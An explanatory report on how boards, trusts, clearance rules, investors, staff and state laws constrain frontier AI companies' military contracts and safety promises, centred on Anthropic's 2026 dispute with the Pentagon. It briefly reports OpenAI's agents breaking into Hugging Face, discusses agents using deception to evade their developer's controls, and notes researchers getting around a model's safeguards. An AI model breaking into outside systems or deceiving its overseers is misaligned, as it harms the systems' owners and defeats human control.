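On paper, the Trust would win a lasting disagreement with the founders over such a contract because its directors form the majority, but a vacancy has weakened its position. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted seven board seats before the listing, four of them for directors elected by the Trust. One of those four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, including both Amodeis. Because Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties, the Trust's directors couldn't outvote the stockholders' directors until the Trust filled the vacancy.

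On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees get a class of shares with votes on certain limited matters. He expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, with the Trust taking over only after enough of them have left. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt by outsiders to take control of it.

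The Trust is also poorly suited to a dispute that moves quickly. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, so trustees who learned of the ultimatum on the first day would have had to form a view, find new directors and get them to act before the deadline. They would have more influence over a dispute that lasts for months, and still more over what kind of chief executive negotiates the next one. According to loops, the company does have to give the Trust advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But the agreement that governs the Trust was not public in early October.

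### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a business it controlled. To reorganise that business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it had to satisfy the attorneys general who supervise charities in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about a quarter of the business. But the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

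OpenAI agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that on safety and security issues the company's directors may consider only its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". A safety committee of the foundation's board can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and must receive all the information its directors regularly get.

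This gives OpenAI's board a stricter rule than Anthropic's, at least for some decisions. Suppose the department asked OpenAI to relax the safety software on its classified system and threatened to cancel the contract. If relaxing it is a safety issue, the directors can't consider the lost revenue. Read literally, the rule also bars them from giving the department's needs independent weight, so they could consider only whether meeting those needs would benefit humanity. But the memorandum doesn't define "safety and security", so an executive who wanted the contract could describe the request as a commercial matter, which would fall under the ordinary balancing duty. The outcome would then depend largely on whether Kolter's committee objected.

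The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen as calling the foundation's control of OpenAI's business "illusory", since he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. Part of the problem is that the two boards have mostly the same members. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required only that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. The other directors can serve on both the board that supervises the business and the board that runs it, and they get annual training on how the two roles differ.

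Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has an outside official with the power to enforce its arrangement. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to certain changes, such as giving up its sole right to appoint directors. Senior company staff must be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter. Disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court.

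People harmed by a government's use of ChatGPT still can't enforce any of this themselves. They would have to persuade either state's elected attorney general to act for them, possibly against the federal government's wishes. Neither attorney general can easily review a decision about a classified contract.

### Google, Microsoft and SpaceX

Alphabet has no stated public benefit and no outside trust. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes through special shares, so other stockholders couldn't force the board to take or refuse defence work. Microsoft is a Washington State corporation with one vote per share, and its directors have broadly similar duties. Both companies have many products, which makes it harder to argue that AI is the central risk their boards must monitor. Even so, in 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a *Caremark* claim against the directors of Boeing,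 a large company that makes airliners, weapons and spacecraft, because they had failed to monitor aircraft safety before two crashes of the 737 MAX.

xAI's position is the most awkward. It became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so the board that answers for Grok also answers for rockets. In April 2025 the Space Force had assigned SpaceX military launches with an expected value of $5.9 billion, whereas xAI's 2025 award had a ceiling of $200 million. Directors who wanted to restrict the military's use of Grok would have to consider what an annoyed customer might do to the larger business, and under ordinary corporate law that would be an excellent reason to give way. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Elon Musk holds shares with extra votes. Texas also lets listed companies block stockholders with less than 3 per cent from suing directors on the company's behalf.

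| Company | Who chooses the directors | What the directors must weigh | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after listing | The Trust chooses a majority, and the founders' share normally decides the rest | Stockholders, people affected and the public benefit | Stockholders with at least $2 million of shares |
| OpenAI | The foundation | Only the mission on safety and security, and the usual balance on other matters | Two state attorneys general, and stockholders with large enough holdings |
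| Alphabet | Stockholders, with the founders holding most votes | The corporation and its stockholders | Stockholders |
| Microsoft | Stockholders, with one vote per share | The corporation's best interests | Stockholders |
| SpaceX | Stockholders, with extra votes for Musk | The corporation's best interests | Stockholders, though Texas law allows a minimum holding |

### Security clearance in the boardroom

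A company that wants classified work needs a facility clearance, which gives the government some say over who runs the company. The federal rule, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), requires personal clearances for the senior manager in charge, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. The agency can also require them for other key managers and directors, but the company can keep some of these people uncleared if it formally excludes them from classified information. While a person's clearance is pending, for example, the board must affirm that the person "will not require, will not have" access. If the agency decides that a parent company needs a clearance, the parent's must be at least as high as its subsidiary's.

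The government can revoke a company's clearance if the company is unable or unwilling to protect secrets or unable to comply with the rule. Refusing a contract term isn't among those grounds. But the company also must not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests" in the agency's judgment, and an official who has just called a supplier a supply chain risk might try to use that phrase. The agency can also suspend a clearance's validity. The company then can't win new classified contracts, but it can continue existing ones if the customer agrees.

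Foreign investors bring more intrusive conditions. The government asks whether a foreign owner could direct the company's affairs in a way that exposes secrets or damages classified work, as eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* puts the test. The remedy depends on the owner's power, according to U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide from the Pentagon's security agency:

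- An owner without enough votes to elect a director usually requires only a board resolution.
- An owner entitled to a board seat, but not in effective control, requires a security control agreement.
- An owner in control can keep its rights under a special security agreement, while American outside directors monitor its decisions. The company's access to secrets is then limited.
- Alternatively, the owner can hand its powers to American proxy holders or trustees.

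The sovereign funds of Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic, and an Abu Dhabi fund has invested in OpenAI. Small holdings like these, without a board seat, would fall at the mild end of the list. At the severe end, the government can effectively shut an owner out of its own company. *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018) notes that this is odd in a field of law whose central goal is to make managers accountable to shareholders.

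Under the middle two arrangements, cleared directors form a permanent security committee. The archived official guide *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* explains that the owner's representative has a say in ordinary business but can't see classified material. The outside directors owe a regulatory duty to keep foreign influence out, in addition to the usual fiduciary duties. ISI Defense's *How FOCI Boards Work* identifies this double duty as the point of friction with their colleagues. Outside directors are also hard to remove. Brower and Capito (2025), in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, warn that a director may respond to an attempted dismissal by complaining to the government of improper control.

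Even at a wholly American company, some directors may know things they aren't allowed to tell the others. If a cleared executive at an AI company learns that a secret programme is using the company's model to follow Americans, which the contract forbids, she can tell only cleared colleagues whom the government agrees need to know. If most directors aren't among them, they may have to vote on ending the contract without learning why anyone proposed it. The board can delegate the decision to a committee of cleared directors, and Delaware law lets the others rely on that committee in good faith. The board should set up the committee before it signs the contract, because after *Marchand* a board with no way of hearing about illegal use would have a poor defence.

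The bodies that oversee the board can also be denied classified information. Kolter's right to information comes from an agreement with a state, and that agreement can't override federal secrecy law. Anthropic's trustees can dismiss directors for mishandling a classified contract, but even a trustee who holds a clearance through other work has no right to read the file. The trustees might have to judge the directors' decision without knowing what the military had done with Claude.

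## Investors, commercial customers and staff

Investors, customers and employees usually know even less than directors about how a military uses a model. But a frontier AI company needs their money and work, which gives them influence over its government contracts, though seldom a legal right to decide them. For example, a pension fund can sue if a prospectus misleads it, but no judge will cancel a Pentagon contract merely because the fund dislikes it. The fund can still complain or sell its shares.

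| Group | What it can enforce in court | What it can do without a legal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Honest disclosure, voting rights and, within limits, directors' duties | Sell, refuse new money, put non-binding proposals to a vote |
| Commercial customers | The service their contracts promise | Leave, or ask for better terms |
| Staff | Pay, and protection from punishment for reporting certain wrongdoing | Resign, object in public, ask managers to turn work down |

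### What a company must tell investors

US securities law requires a company to disclose certain facts if they are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important, so a company doesn't have to report every dispute with officials. For something that may never happen, such as a threatened ban, the company has to consider both how likely it is and how much damage it would do. A modest risk of losing a tenth of all sales is therefore material, even though actually losing a small contract may not be.

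Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation S-K, a company preparing to list its shares must describe material lawsuits, including any it knows the government is planning, and the main risks of investing in it. It must also disclose known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, and any material part of its business that the government could end by cancelling contracts.

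A company faces the most legal risk from leaving something out when it first sells shares to the public. Buyers can then sue it over a material misstatement, or over the omission of a fact that the rules required, without proving that it meant to deceive them. The risk is lower once the shares are trading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission doesn't violate the SEC's main rule against misleading statements, so investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A listed company may therefore be safe from a suit under that rule if it says nothing about an official's private request, but not if it claims excellent relations with the government while officials are threatening to blacklist it.

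Investors also can't learn much about secret work. An SEC rule keeps classified information out of registration statements, so investors may learn how much a company earns from defence but not what its models do in that work.

### What Anthropic disclosed

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risks take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's October filing. Anthropic wrote that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". Acknowledging that this criticism has already occurred is legally useful, because the Ninth Circuit has held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

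*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks a backlash could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. The filing also covers the supply chain case, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possibility that export controls will return. Anthropic doesn't name President Trump, and it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

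In a version of the prospectus that Reuters saw in early October, Anthropic said the February measures might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect the company, so they list almost every risk and say little about how likely each one is. But the warnings also make future refusals easier, because someone who buys the shares after reading them will struggle to claim that Anthropic hid the risk that its principles could reduce its revenue.

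### What a refusal costs

The contract that Anthropic risked in February was small relative to its revenue. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Particle News put Anthropic's annualised revenue at roughly $14 billion in February and $47 billion by the time the company filed confidentially for its listing. The contract was worth at most 0.7 per cent of revenue at the start of the dispute and 0.2 per cent a few months later. This fits the company's statement, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), that government agencies provide less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue.

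Losing other customers would cost far more. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Because it was asking for emergency relief, it had a reason to estimate high, but it could lose that much without a mass departure of customers. The following table starts from February's $14 billion.

| What happens | Approximate loss per year |
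|---|---|
| The department cancels the contract | Up to $100 million |
| It cancels, and 1 per cent of other sales go too | $240 million |
| It cancels, and 5 per cent of other sales go too | $800 million |
| It cancels, and 10 per cent of other sales go too | $1.5 billion |

The department had little leverage as a customer. Losing customers who provide 1/140 of its revenue would cost Anthropic as much as losing the contract. Even a one in ten chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $200 million, twice the contract's yearly maximum. Most of the department's leverage came from Hegseth's threat to make military contractors drop Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this threat.

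Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the months after the ban, though a judge blocked the ban within a month and sales might have grown even faster without it. A company growing that fast can absorb a dispute that would badly hurt a supplier more dependent on the government. SpaceX, for example, told its investors that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business.

The June export-control order, which led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for 18 days, could also have cost it more than the contract's full $200 million. Anthropic takes in $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. If the shutdown cost it a tenth of its sales over those 18 days, it lost about $230 million. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) wrote that the problem for investors is that the government can shut the company down.

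### What customers can do

Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, tried to reassure customers the day after the designation arrived. He wrote that the designation applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. But a manager at a firm with some defence work might have dropped Claude anyway, because switching to another model is often fairly cheap and a mistake could have lost the firm its defence contracts.

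Customers who stay with a supplier can bargain for better terms. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that some customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. A bank might ask for the right to cancel if the government restricts its supplier, or for prompt notice of any order that could interrupt the service. Each of these clauses would make the supplier's next dispute with officials more expensive.

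Microsoft filed its own court brief supporting Anthropic on 10 March. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic*, Microsoft argued that Anthropic's products were a foundation of its own military offerings, so enforcing the designation immediately could harm the armed forces. Microsoft also had a financial interest in Anthropic, having agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in the company, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In May 2026, Microsoft accepted the department's "lawful operational use" clause for its own AI, with wording similar to the term Anthropic had been punished for refusing.

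### Investors' money and votes

While a company is private, its investors' main sanction is to refuse it more money. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's investors were divided over the dispute. One, speaking anonymously, recalled how frightened Amodei had looked when he talked about the risks of AI, and thought language models would succeed only if people could trust them. Investors still funded the company, which later raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February.

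Another group of investors filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in which they argued that the department had exceeded its legal and constitutional authority. The group included the Nathan Cummings Foundation, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and the Freedom Economy Business Association. Their law firm describes them as "values-led" in an account published by Chambers. Investors who choose companies partly for their values have an obvious interest in whether a government may punish a company for acting on those values. Amazon and Google, which have far more money at stake in Anthropic, filed nothing in their own names in the D.C. Circuit, though both belong to a trade association that did.

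Stockholders of a listed company can also propose a vote on military or surveillance contracts. Under thresholds that the SEC set in 2020, someone who has held $25,000 of stock for a year, or $2,000 for three years, may submit a proposal. These votes are normally advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority. In 2019, Amazon's stockholders voted on a proposal to stop selling facial recognition to governments unless the board found that it didn't contribute to rights violations. Fewer than 3 per cent of votes were in favour, while a proposal for an independent study got more than a quarter. This was only one company's meeting, but it suggests that investors would rather ask for information than give up sales.

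Such proposals have even less chance of passing where founders hold most of the votes, as they do at Alphabet and will at Anthropic. Companies also found it easier to keep proposals off the ballot in the 2026 season, because in November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped reviewing most of the companies' reasons for excluding them.

### Amazon's several roles

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and it marked up the value of its Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing capacity and sells access to Claude through its cloud, including to government customers. But it also develops competing models and sells its own services to the Pentagon.

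These roles give Amazon conflicting interests in any dispute between Anthropic and the government. As an investor and reseller, it gains when Anthropic can sell its models. As a military contractor, it has good reason to avoid antagonizing the department. If Hegseth's ban had taken effect as he wrote it, Amazon could not have hosted Claude, and Anthropic would have lost computing capacity as well as customers.

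Amazon probably has little formal say over how Anthropic responds. Anthropic told investors that its non-voting Class N stock belongs mainly to "strategic business partners", a description that fits Amazon. Amazon's leverage comes mainly from the computing capacity it supplies. Anthropic has reduced its reliance on Amazon by getting capacity from Google and Broadcom and renting a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's businesses. But Google and Musk's SpaceX also sell competing models to the Pentagon, so Anthropic now depends on several of its rivals.

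Officials issued the June order after Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon had a financial reason to want Fable on sale, so its researchers were less likely to be trying to damage a rival. But another partner might exaggerate a flaw for commercial reasons. Officials who receive such a warning should test it themselves before they shut a product down, and should tell the developer where it came from so that the developer can respond.

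### Staff who object

Hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it (Zeff, 2026: *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). They signed in their personal capacities and included Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist. They appealed to the national interest, warning that punishing a leading AI company would harm America's "industrial and scientific competitiveness". The warning is more self-interested because their own employers could have faced the same treatment, but this doesn't make it less relevant.

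In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) called the department's action "exceptionally retributive" and said that it helped nobody, including the military. Irpan had considered that signing might harm his career but didn't expect it to do much harm. He wrote that he generally likes to build up career capital but sees no point in having it if he never uses it for things he believes in.

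Employees also pressed their managers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* describes two letters. One called on executives at Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances and to be open about their contracts with immigration agencies. In the other, Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to "stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands.

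The second letter was meant to prevent a repeat of what followed the Project Maven protest, when Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work that Google gave up (Fortune, 2026). It failed, and OpenAI and later Google signed with the department. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, saying that surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation than they got.

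Resignations may also become less of a threat as models do more of the work, because a company will have fewer employees to persuade. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research.

### Reporting wrongdoing

An employee who reports a crime has much more legal protection than one who objects to a lawful contract. A federal statute protects defence contractors' staff who report a violation of law related to a contract, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. They can report these to an inspector general, a member of Congress or the managers responsible for investigating misconduct. The statute refers to contracts and grants, so its coverage of work under an "other transaction" like Anthropic's 2025 award is less certain. Another federal law protects employees of listed companies who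 report securities fraud.

California's SB 53 protects staff who work on severe safety risks at frontier developers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report those risks. But the law focuses on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, so it might not cover secret surveillance of a million Americans.

Suppose an engineer with a security clearance discovers that an agency is using her company's model to track protesters. If she reasonably believes this is illegal, she can tell an inspector general who is cleared to hear it. If she tells a newspaper, she may face prosecution even if she is right about the law. If government lawyers have approved the programme and she objects only on moral grounds, whistleblower law may not protect her. She can ask for other work or resign. Open protest is risky. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after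 sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

### The government as shareholder

A government can also buy part of a supplier. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earths miner, and guaranteed a minimum price for its output. In August, the Commerce Department arranged to take about 10 per cent of Intel and promised to vote with the board on most matters. According to Nolan, the political risks that Anthropic disclosed to investors in its filing include a more drastic step, nationalisation.

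A 10 per cent stake in an AI company wouldn't let officials rewrite its usage policy, because stockholders don't manage the business. A "golden share" could give them more control. The one the US government obtained in U.S. Steel in 2025 lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A similar share that covered changes to a usage policy would give officials a legal right to block new restrictions. The Department of War had no such right in its talks with Anthropic.

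Even a small government stake in an AI company would create a conflict of interest. If the government owned a tenth of OpenAI and then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, some of Anthropic's customers would presumably move to OpenAI, raising the value of the government's shares. Even if the designation were justified, Anthropic and every other supplier that competes with OpenAI would have a new reason to question it.

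In June 2026, a Senate defence panel proposed guardrails on the Pentagon's direct equity investments, along with a board to oversee the investments and briefings on them, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). For AI suppliers, the most useful guardrail would be to bar officials who manage a stake from taking part in decisions about which companies to buy from or exclude.

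## Published principles: when a company's own words bind it

Investors, customers and staff can usually point to a contract or a statute when a company breaks its word. Members of the public often have only what the company has published about how it will behave. Frontier AI companies publish four kinds of text that people loosely call their principles:

- A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a model.
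- A safety framework explains how the developer tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them.
- Rules for the model's own behaviour describe how the developer wants the model to act, and the developer uses them in training. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec.
- A public pledge is a promise to a government or to everyone, such as a promise not to build weapons.

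| Text | Who can change it | Notice of a change | Does it bind government customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The company | Often an email or a post on its website | Only as far as their contracts say so |
| Safety framework | The company, usually with its board's approval | In California, publication with reasons within 30 days of a material change | It covers models, whoever buys them |
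| Rules for the model | The company | Usually none, though some companies ask for comments | Special government models may follow other rules |
| Public pledge | The company, by withdrawing it | None | It depends on the wording |

The exceptions for governments are easiest to see in usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* reserves the company's right to agree different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The factors it weighs include the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it has, according to Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*.

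Reading only the public policy can therefore mislead people. It bans using Claude for weapons targeting and for tracking people in "battlefield management", yet the military's Maven targeting system reportedly used Claude during the war with Iran. In December 2025, the page on exceptions said that the ban on "malicious cyber operations" still applied to government customers. A court later found that by January the Department of War's terms allowed offensive cyber operations. A reader couldn't tell whether the page was out of date or Anthropic didn't consider an authorised military attack malicious.

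### How a promise acquires legal force

The simplest way to bind a company to its published principles is to put them in a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) "are a contract between you and Anthropic" and include the usage policy, but most of the policy's obligations fall on the user. European customers, who contract with an Irish subsidiary, also agree in advance to later changes made under the terms. A person whom an agency tracks with Claude isn't a party to these terms and can't enforce them. An agency or company that wants to rely on a supplier's principles should copy a dated version into its own contract with the supplier, so that the supplier can't change them alone.

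Consumer-protection law can apply even without a contract term. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them, and it has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. It has also limited how companies revise those policies. In 2004, it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information, but rented it to marketers and then rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC objected to Gateway applying the new policy to information it had collected under the old one.

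A broken promise about weapons fits this law less well, because a customer who pays for help with spreadsheets may lose nothing when the same company sells to an army. But California courts have defined advertising broadly. In 2002, the state's highest court let an activist sue Nike over its public statements about conditions in the factories that made its shoes, because Nike made them partly to sell shoes. Nike settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether the statements were false. Voters later limited such suits to people who have lost money or property, but the attorney general can still bring them.

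Investors can sue over misleading statements too, but judges often treat ethical principles as too vague to mislead anyone. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had deceived investors by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The judges considered the code aspirational. It is much easier to prove that "we test every model for biological risks before release" is false than to disprove "we are committed to responsible AI". All these legal routes therefore give cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments.

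### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have removed some of that choice by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it. The laws apply in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them side by side:

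| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

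All three states require a report within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. Developers must also publish a report on each new model and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks. An honest and reasonable mistake is a defence.

Legislators weakened the California and New York laws before they took effect. California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis. New York made similar cuts, from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York also dropped outside audits and whistleblower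 protection. Anthropic, with annual revenue of $47 billion, takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. The penalty alone is too small to deter a company, though an official finding that a developer lied about safety could drive customers away.

The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that a developer follows its framework. Illinois's private audits are meant to fill that gap. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. California's law would have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the agents had used deception to get around the company's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

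A developer can also change its framework and then follow the new version. In California it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, but the law doesn't require the reasons to be good. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework that contains its best-known promises, says that the company deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If one of those documents is the framework that California can enforce, Anthropic could depart from the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking its legal duty to follow its framework. It still couldn't legally lie about having done so, because the ban on false statements covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general.

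### Do the laws reach models built only for governments?

As written, the three laws mostly cover models sold to governments. None exempts a model because of who buys it. Their computing threshold counts both the original training and later adjustments, so a government version of a large commercial model is covered. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a "third party", which would ordinarily include a government agency.

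But all three exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. If the military uses a model to plan a lawful strike that kills 60 people, the developer doesn't have to treat that danger as catastrophic in its framework. Again, the outcome depends on who decides what is lawful. Loss of control that causes a death or injury is still a reportable incident in its own right. The exclusion also covers only federal activity, so it doesn't help a developer that sells to a state police force or a foreign ministry.

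California's law also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If an agency's contract forbade the company to disclose an incident on a military network, the duty to report it to California would probably lapse. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain no similar clause, though federal secrecy law would override them too. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which might leave out a model trained in California and run on a classified network in Virginia.

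The public would learn little about such a model in any case. Developers can redact information when national security requires it, as long as they describe the redaction where possible and keep the full text for five years. Their report on each model only has to list "generally applicable" restrictions on its use, so special terms for one agency can stay private. A company also can't report an incident on a classified network if it doesn't know about it.

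### The promises to the White House

Before these laws existed, governments mostly asked companies for promises. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments.

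The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. One indicator was whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

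The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Palantir scored 36.7, and Apple came last with 13.3. xAI never signed, so the promise did not apply to it.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 22.9 per cent in one place, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower number.

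A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments called for publishing information, and developers have good reasons to keep security details private. Some high scores mean little too, since several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio when they didn't make any. Wang and colleagues also can't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour, since a company might have done the same things anyway. The study shows most clearly that nobody outside the companies could tell whether they had kept their promises. The White House had set up no way to check, and some of the wording, such as "advancing privacy", was so loose that the researchers had to decide for themselves what would satisfy it.

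### Promises that companies withdrew

OpenAI's usage policy once banned "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January 2024, the company removed those words in a rewrite it presented as a clarification. It kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. After The Intercept noticed the change, OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI won its Pentagon award of up to $200 million about 17 months later.

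Google's pledge lasted longer. After the Project Maven protests in 2018, the company promised not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

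Anthropic's biggest withdrawal was from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 policy "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training" if its safety measures fell behind its models, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

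Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for revising its policy: its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and its published safety goals are "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

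Anthropic published four versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more between February and July 2026. Most of the recent changes may have been small, but an outsider would have had to compare the texts every few weeks to know what the company was promising.

### Can a promise constrain the company that wrote it?

Thomas Hobbes put the sceptical argument in 1651, when he wrote of rulers and their own laws that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". By this argument, a promise that a company can drop whenever it becomes burdensome only describes the company's current plans. All three withdrawals fit this view. OpenAI and Google dropped limits that hindered sales to military customers, and Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause that might have let its rivals overtake it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers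 concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless.

A common argument is that a company that breaks a public promise has to explain itself to reporters and to employees who may have joined because of the promise. A promise can also change what a company does while it is in force. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against biological and chemical weapons, which it put into use in May 2025. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, but the claim is plausible, because engineers take notice of a deadline tied to a product launch.

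Companies have faced fairly minor consequences so far for withdrawing promises. None is known to have lost a large customer over it, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the months after it gave up its promise to pause. Companies that never promised anything face no such consequences, so if critics attack only those that revise their promises, the others may learn not to make any.

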